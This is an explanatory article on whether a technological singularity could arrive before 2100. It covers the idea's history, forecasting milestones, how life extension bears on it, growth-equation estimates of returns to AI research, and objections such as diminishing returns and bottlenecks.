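# Will a technological singularity arrive before 2100, and how does life extension bear on human-level AI?

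## What is a technological singularity, and what would count as one before 2100?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves itself and makes technological change too fast for people to predict or follow. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined, such as zero for 1/x, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Most people who expect a technological singularity think it will start once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the research that produces better AI. Some of them believe it has already started, others think it is decades away, and many scientists and engineers doubt it will ever come.

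### Where the idea came from

The earliest known mention of a technological singularity is a single sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, people's lives could no longer go on in their familiar form. He did not date the conversation, make clear who used the word "singularity", or mention thinking machines.

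Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

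Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and used the word in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He wrote there that the arrival of intelligences greater than our own would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held back progress in the meantime.

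Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, it will speed up and will include making still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He saw four ways to create such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had been considering only ordinary progress, and without superhuman minds he expected no more than a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a world without a singularity, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up".

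The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and gave it a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, with people merging with their machines and able to "live as long as we want". The growth rates he projected stay finite and look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced themselves. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and kept the date, "around 2045".

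That date has an odd basis, as reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Kurzweil put the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Extrapolating the price of computing, he expected the world to manufacture that much capacity every year by the early 2030s and a billion times as much every year by the mid-2040s. He set the singularity at that billionfold level. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption would come only at that level, since machines would have matched all human brains a decade earlier. The multiplier has since shrunk, though the date has not changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil, quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, while in the lecture covered by MIT's *Ray Kurzweil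 ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) he spoke of a millionfold.

### Three claims under one name

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the singularity was already here (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In October Jack Clark of Anthropic told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund much the same, pointing to AI that had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously (Clark, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Kurzweil's predicted date is still nineteen years away. The three men may agree on the facts but mean different things by "singularity".

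Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, identified three schools of thought on what "singularity" means, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil): technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
- The event horizon (Vinge): minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, since predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart.
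- The intelligence explosion (Good): intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away, each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until it meets physical limits.

As Yudkowsky observed, the core claims support each other, but the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI rejects both the claim that the future is unpredictable and the claim that progress will suddenly speed up.

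Acceleration, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other two. Acceleration has already done so. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2005, and human engineers with ever better tools produced most of that gain. A horizon could occur without an explosion if a laboratory built one machine wiser than any person and the machine found no way to improve on itself, since people still couldn't understand its plans. An explosion could begin after decades of stagnation, without earlier acceleration. It could also stop after a few doublings for lack of chips, in which case people could still predict a fair amount about the following decade. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production. If the software loop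 is strong enough to run alone, AI could improve very quickly while the world's factories changed little.

The strong horizon claim is the least convincing of these claims. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In his example, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a spectator who could not guess any of its moves could still have predicted that it would beat an amateur, so it is possible to know quite a lot about a result without knowing how it will come about.

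Under the definition that opened this section, a singularity is an intelligence explosion that causes a mild form of the event horizon, so acceleration alone does not count.

### What forecasters actually forecast

Most forecasters avoid the word "singularity" and ask about events that an observer could check. Four such events matter here, and they fall in a rough order.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work. Definitions vary, which changes the date at which AGI would count as having arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, whereas the large surveys of AI researchers ask about machines that outperform people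 at every task. A fair test would give AI and skilled professionals the same real assignments from across the mental occupations, including some that take months, and have judges grade the results without knowing who produced them. Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute because models often reach the maximum score on the leading ones within two years of the benchmarks' release.

Automation of all jobs is a stricter criterion, because it includes work such as nursing and roofing and because machines would have to be cheap as well as capable. Employment statistics would show that employers had stopped hiring people except where customers insist on a human being. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for full automation of labour it was 2116. They say that full automation requires economic deployment as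 well as capability. They also report that wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact size of the gap may not mean much.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Vinge distinguished a mind like ours running much faster from one that is qualitatively better, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce a single human insight. Speed is easy to measure, but quality is harder because human judges may not be able to follow the work. They can still check its results, such as proofs that a computer verifies, chips that run, and drugs that pass their trials. A steady run of such results in many fields, beyond what the best human teams could produce with the same time and money, would show that an AI was superintelligent.

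Explosive economic growth commonly means that world output grows by about 30% a year. In recent decades it has grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles the economy in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles every 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. Economists could identify this growth from national accounts, provided the rate held for several years and was not a rebound from a war or a slump. Forecasters also use a looser standard, transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could meet this standard over several decades without growth ever reaching 30%.

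Reaching one milestone does not guarantee the next. An AI could match every accountant but cost more than hiring one, in which case no accountant would lose a job. Vinge had little doubt that superhuman machines would follow shortly after human-equivalent ones, but that depends on whether the AI doing the research improves faster than the research gets harder. Even with a superintelligence, growth could stay modest for years if it has to wait for ore, power stations and clinical trials. The order is not fixed either. AI might surpass the best mathematicians long before any robot can rewire an old house.

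The probabilities of these steps also multiply, so a forecaster who is confident about human-level AI may still think the full sequence unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, that superintelligence then has a 50% chance of following by that date, and that explosive growth has a 50% chance after that. The chance of all three is 20%.

On the definition used here, a singularity before 2100 would have to meet two conditions. AI systems would do nearly all the work of designing their successors, and technology outside computing would be changing so much faster than before that specialists could not keep up with their own fields. Explosive growth would be the best public evidence of the second condition. Human-level AI would not be enough, and neither would a superintelligence that arrived and then stalled. Even a singularity that met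 both conditions may have no clear starting date. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, contrasted a "hard takeoff", over in a very short time, with a "soft" one that takes years and whose beginning and end remain debatable. If Altman and Clark are right, it is the soft kind, since nothing like 30% growth has appeared in the statistics.

### Timelines and lifespans

A forecaster's *timeline* for an event is best pictured as a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall. An invented timeline might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 80% by 2100 and 85% ever. Its median is 2045, where the curve crosses 50%, and the chance of an arrival between 2045 and 2100 is 80% minus 50%, or 30%. The other 15% is the chance that the event never happens, which means this timeline has no average date.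 A single quoted year is usually the median, so two people who both say 2045 may still give 60% and 95% for 2100. If 2045 passes without the event and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance of an arrival by 2100 drops from 80% to 60%, because 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall between 2045 and 2100.

For the human side, we need a curve that falls over time, showing the chance that a person is still alive. The *mortality hazard* is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year dies during it. Multiplying the chances of surviving each year gives the chance of being alive at a later date. If the hazard stayed at 1%, about 74% of people would still be alive after thirty years. Real hazards roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so someone who starts at 1% has only about a 24% chance of surviving thirty years.

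*Period* life expectancy, the figure newspapers report, is how long people would live on average if the death rates at every age in one calendar year never changed. *Cohort* life expectancy is how long people born in a given year actually live on average. When death rates are falling, the cohort figure is higher, because a child born in 2026 will have the medicine of 2080 at age 54. The cohort figure is the relevant one for who will live to see human-level AI, but statisticians can't know it for certain until nearly everyone in the cohort has died, so for people alive today it is a forecast.

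Life extension here means medicine that lengthens life by slowing or repairing ageing, beyond treating single diseases. Its most ambitious goal is *longevity escape velocity*, a hypothetical rate of progress at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In an interview covered by TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, Kurzweil put the present gain at about four months a year and expected it to reach a full year by 2032 for people who are diligent about their health. At the present rate he gives, someone with thirty years left today would have about twenty-nine years and four months left a year from now; at escape velocity, they would still have at least thirty. People would not be immortal even then, because accidents would still kill them and progress would have to continue at that rate or faster.

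Life extension bears on the singularity in two ways. First, it affects who will be alive when a singularity arrives. A person aged forty in 2026 would be 114 in 2100 and, at present death rates, has almost no chance of living that long. Unless medicine lowers those rates, that person is far more likely to see a singularity that arrives in 2045 than one that arrives in 2095. Second, it affects what the people alive at the time stand to gain or lose. AI that sped up medical research might give them decades of extra life, or far more, but the same AI, if it went badly wrong, could take away the years they would otherwise have lived. An eighty-year-old has few of those years to lose and may not live to see a later, safer attempt, while a child of eight has most of a lifetime at stake and has time to wait.

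## How could AI set off runaway technological progress?

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Most later work has focused on the last premise, because economists can write it as an equation and try to measure the quantity that determines whether it is true.

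### Chalmers's argument

In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. Before long there will be AI, unless a defeater gets in the way.
2. AI will soon lead to AI+, with the same exception.
3. AI+ will soon lead to AI++, with the same exception.

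Chalmers concludes from three premises that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long, barring defeaters. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so all three premises could be true and superintelligence might still not arrive until 2250. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He kept this definition narrow because the argument would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

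Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The premise looks much safer now, because Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

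The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods of making intelligence do not extend past the human level. Biological reproduction is one, and brain simulation is probably another, since copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning does extend past it, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Rejecting this premise would mean believing that the limit on intelligence, or on our ability to build it, lies right at the human level, which would be quite a coincidence.

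The argument depends most on its third premise, which Chalmers supports by induction. If each machine can build a machine that is significantly more intelligent than itself, a long enough chain of them ends in AI++. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. Good's reasoning establishes only that each machine builds a smarter one, which is true in both cases.

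Chalmers defends the thesis by pointing out that small differences in design ability already have large effects. Turing gave us the computer, while an average person would have given us nothing important. This is suggestive, but it compares two people at one moment. For the thesis to be true, gains must hold up over dozens of generations while the remaining problems get harder, and Turing's career is little evidence of whether they would.

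The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore drops intelligence from the argument, which then needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. Whether ability in science or diplomacy would rise with programming is an open question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a similar worry in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as fast at the work that matters to the rest of the economy. That would be an intelligence explosion of a sort, but not a singularity, because technology outside computing would keep advancing at its usual pace.

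Chalmers claimed only a *prima facie* case for an intelligence explosion. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, since people or the machines might decide not to build the next generation.

### The growth equation

To put a number on the proportionality thesis, economists replace intelligence with something easier to measure, the efficiency of AI software. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory gets the same result from half the computing. Software here covers training techniques, model architectures and the way programmers implement algorithms, as opposed to chips and the money that buys them, a division that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out. Following a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, they write:

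growth rate of A = S^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, S is research effort, and the growth rate is the proportional increase in A over time, such as a percentage per year. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but if λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5, the growth rate for a team of constant size halves once efficiency has quadrupled.

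While people do the research, S rises only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, S rises with A, because a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when the software is twice as efficient. Replacing S with A makes the growth rate A^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if r is below 1, progress slows down. When λ is 1, the equation also makes A proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r. Efficiency then doubles r times whenever cumulative research doubles, so researchers can estimate r from historical data.

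If λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 8 months |

At r = 0.7, successive doublings of efficiency take 6, 8, 11 and 15 months, and so on, so progress never stops but keeps slowing down. At r = 2, they take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first, because 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … adds up to 3.4. On paper, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after about twenty months, a pattern mathematicians call hyperbolic growth.

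Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996 described an older version of the idea, the "speed explosion". It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers themselves run on the computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them fit within four years. This is the extreme case of the same equation in which β is zero, meaning research never gets harder. But Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

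A lower λ weakens the acceleration but doesn't reverse it. With λ = 0.5 and r = 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 6.3 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.4 times.

No real process reaches the infinity. In the r = 2 example, the fourth doubling would have to take about two months and the twentieth six hours, but training a leading model currently takes about three months. Energy is finite, as Chalmers points out, and so is the room for improvement. If software could become a trillion times more efficient before it ran into physical limits, that would allow forty doublings, which is many but not infinitely many. The value of r probably also falls as those limits come closer. The equation must therefore stop holding at some point before the date it gives, but we can't work out from it how long before.

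Progress could also speed up dramatically if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with AI as good as expert researchers and costing about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. S would therefore jump when AI took over the research, before any feedback loop had time to take effect. Suppose it jumps a hundredfold, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.7. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then gradually slows, returning to its old pace only after efficiency has risen about 46,000-fold. This example overstates the jump, because real automation would arrive in stages and would need chips for experiments as well as for researchers, but society could still change a great deal within a few years.

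### Estimates of r for AI software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs over a period when both grew steadily. Cunningham and colleagues collected widely varying estimates of both. By one estimate, the efficiency of basic model training triples every year, while by another, the efficiency of the whole process rises tenfold. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples and staff grows 2.5-fold, r is 1.2 (the calculation uses logarithms of the growth factors). Using chips instead of staff gives 0.9. With tenfold efficiency growth, r is 2.5 using staff and 1.9 using chips. Plausible estimates can therefore lead a forecaster to predict either runaway progress (r above 1) or a fizzle (r below 1).

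The simple method of dividing the growth rates may also overestimate r. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI applied more careful statistics to a chess engine, computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. They had the best data for the chess engine, Stockfish, and estimated its r at 0.825, but could not rule out a value of 1 or more. They also found that the simple method probably overstates r substantially for chess.

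Chess engines are not language models, and the other fields gave higher figures. Epoch's estimates run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several fields, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default. According to Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for kinds of AI progress other than efficiency and making other adjustments. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an earlier paper by Davidson and Daniel Eth, used historical estimates of this kind and treated runaway progress in software as a real possibility. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop would speed up by itself.

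Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, obtained estimates of r both above and below 1. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill also considered the chips that researchers need for experiments, whose number does not grow when the software improves. If those chips account for about two-thirds of research output, the effective r falls to about a third of its value, well below 1.

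Even a reliable estimate of r would not show whether progress would run away, because the simple equation assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply r by how strongly AI capabilities respond to efficiency and by how strongly research effort responds to capabilities. For runaway progress, the product must exceed 1, and by their rough estimate it does not yet.

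On this evidence, the odds seem about even. The central estimates are a little above 1, but the ranges extend far to both sides, and the estimate with the best data is a little below 1. All of the estimates describe human researchers, and AI researchers may not run into diminishing returns at the same rate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for hyperbolic growth anyway.

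### Loops through software, chip design and chip production

Besides the software loop, there could be two hardware loops, in which AI designs better chips and AI-controlled robots build more of them. Forethought compares the three loops using numbers it calls very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay at the start | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
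| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at chip designers and chip-equipment makers | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories | Building a factory: years | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

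Forethought is more confident that the slower loops would speed up. The reason is clearest for chip production. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles their output, which gives r = 1 without any new ideas. Any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1, unless raw materials get harder to extract faster than technology improves. In chip design, each past doubling of hardware research has brought roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. That figure somewhat overstates the effect AI would have, because the research included expensive laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking.

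AI is likely to automate software work first, because that work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. Chip design depends more on physical experiments and on know-how that engineers pass on in person. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to advance.

The delays limit how suddenly this could happen. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days. Forethought considers this very unlikely, and says even a model with very aggressive assumptions gives a takeoff of months. If software alone drives the explosion, improvements could come every few months at first, or more often where engineers can upgrade an existing model without retraining it. An explosion that needs new chip designs would take many months to get going, and one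 that needs new factories would take years.

Better technology would shorten these delays, so progress could speed up further. Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) could eventually double about once a day, roughly a hundred times the recent pace. Part of the evidence is that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number in about a day. This isn't strong evidence, because a fly's brain can't run whatever program you give it, and flexible computing hardware may take much longer to make.

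The loops can also reinforce each other. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together and about 90% for all three, setting aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. In their model the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.7 and an economic one with a strength of 0.4 would produce runaway progress together, even though each would die out alone.

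The debate over whether r for software is above or below 1 is mostly about whether an explosion could happen within a year or two of AI taking over AI research. Even without such an explosion, the slow loops may be enough for a singularity before 2100. A 100,000-fold expansion of chip production is about seventeen doublings. At two years per doubling, it would take 34 years, so it could still finish before 2100 if capable robots arrived by 2060. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the chip loops drive the acceleration later.

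### The argument from growth history

The idea of a self-reinforcing loop is much older than AI. For most of history, people filled the role that AI researchers have in the equation. More people had more ideas, some of those ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Population growth did speed up over the centuries, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years, and the curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It puts the population in any year at 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date (raised to the power 0.99, which makes little difference), so the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve.

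That day passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The curve did well for decades before it failed. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, thirty years after publication, when there were 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gives 6.9 billion, against a real figure of about 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gives 27 billion, against 7.8 billion. But the growth rate already showed in 1990 that the curve was wrong. The real rate had peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and was falling, while the curve required 2.7% by 1990 and a higher rate every year after that.

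The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because humanity ran out of food or space. Extra resources stopped producing extra people, and nothing in two thousand years of data had suggested that this would happen. A hyperbolic curve is certain to fail at some point before it reaches infinity, but a close fit to the past is poor evidence about when. In 1960, it would have been more useful to ask whether each link in the loop still held, starting with the one between wealth and births.

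David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did the exercise for economic output, with much better statistics. He used estimates of gross world product back to 10,000 BC and built random shocks into the model to produce a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Most of the historical data fell close to the middle of the model's range. Extended forwards, the model makes an explosion all but inevitable, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not take this as a straightforward forecast, pointing out that infinite output contradicts physics and that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for two centuries. When he added natural resources that can run out, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human system is unstable, not that growth is destined to take off.

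The date 2047 deserves little weight. Estimates of output in the distant past are mostly population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, so for most of those 12,000 years Roodman was fitting something close to von Foerster's curve. World economic growth has also slowed since the 1960s, from around 5% a year to around 3%, while a hyperbolic curve requires it to rise. Kurzweil's nearby date of 2045 and Roodman's 2047 don't support each other, since Kurzweil's comes from the price of computing and Roodman's from estimates of past output.

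Von Foerster's failure doesn't undermine the AI argument, though. His loop did speed up for many centuries, so such loops are possible. It broke because people chose to have smaller families, and the AI loop doesn't depend on family size. If AI can do research, a richer world can once again turn its wealth into more researchers by buying more chips to run them on, and growth could start to accelerate again. When that might happen depends on when AI can do the research, which can't be predicted by extrapolating past population or output.

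## What could stop a singularity or delay it past 2100?

Some objections to a singularity, if correct, mean it can never happen, while others imply only a delay. An obstacle that appeared today would have to last 74 years, about as long as commercial computers have existed, to delay a singularity past 2100.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against a singularity in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. He points out that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, which he thinks is too slow to count as an explosion.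 But a twenty-year rise could easily happen before 2100, so a singularity could still arrive this century even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion.

He expects growth to slow partly because the supply of discoveries is finite and researchers make the easiest ones first. For example, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for less than one in the 2000s.

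The best data on this come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so each researcher now produces about 1/41 as much growth. At that rate, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

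One reply is that it is strange to expect a constant number of people to produce a constant growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and that it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first.

A better reply comes from the same paper, in which Bloom and colleagues estimated β, the exponent in the growth equation that measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. It is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy as a whole. Chip research lost productivity quickly only because chips improved so quickly. Suppose that AI permanently makes research effort a hundred times as large. Progress jumps, then slows as the easy ideas run out. It falls back to its old pace once the technology is ten billion times better if β is 0.2, but once it is just under four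 times better if β is 3.4.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is therefore a weak objection to runaway progress in computing, but a fairly strong one to runaway progress in everything else, which a singularity also needs. Outside computing, research effort would have to keep multiplying rather than jump once, which could happen if a richer economy kept buying more AI researchers. One commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper makes this point, arguing that standard growth models with steeply diminishing returns still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most economically useful work. Another reply concedes that diminishing returns aren't decisive but treats them as one of several reasons for doubt, which seems right.

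### Doubts about the loop itself

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains.

Whether growth looks slow depends on the units, at least in games. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill at chess, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is the true one, so the argument doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly. Thorstad can still fairly ask anyone who predicts a thousandfold gain in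 intelligence what quantity would grow that much.

When the AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near* in the mid-2010s, he expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, but no runaway growth. He thought one of the strongest arguments against runaway growth was that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had enabled computers to recognise speech, but people still had to improve deep learning themselves. This was a good argument at the time, but it is much weaker now because AI systems write much of the code for their successors and complete research tasks that take experts hours or days.

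Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point, given that Copernicus and Darwin taught us to distrust theories in which people are special. It matters because AI has to replace human researchers. Once it can, the research workforce grows with the supply of chips instead of graduates. Nobody knows whether an AI has to match a typical researcher or the best one for that to happen, and Walsh is right that machines could pass the average person without triggering a singularity.

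His last argument comes from computational complexity. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items. No computer can solve certain other problems at all. These limits are permanent, but people face them too, and engineers have made a great deal of progress by settling for approximate answers. Complexity limits what a superintelligence could do, but it gives us little reason to think that technology couldn't advance much faster than it does now.

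### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work go 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.8 days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 20.8 days and is only 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Thorstad makes the same calculation for a process in which nine-tenths of the steps speed up, and finds a limit of ten times.

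However, if better planning cut the slow part from 20 days to 10, the project would take 10.8 days and run 9.3 times faster. Assuming a fixed list of tasks overstates bottlenecks, because researchers who suddenly have unlimited help with one part of their work will reorganise the rest.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far such reorganising can go. When σ is close to zero, plenty of one input is useless without the others, but when σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of another. Charles Jones, who devised the growth equation, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 −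 σ)). The table shows the result for a share of one-third, roughly the share they assume for all the work that people could do remotely on a computer.

| σ | Output after a third of the work becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times as large |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as large |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times as large |
| 1 or more | No limit |

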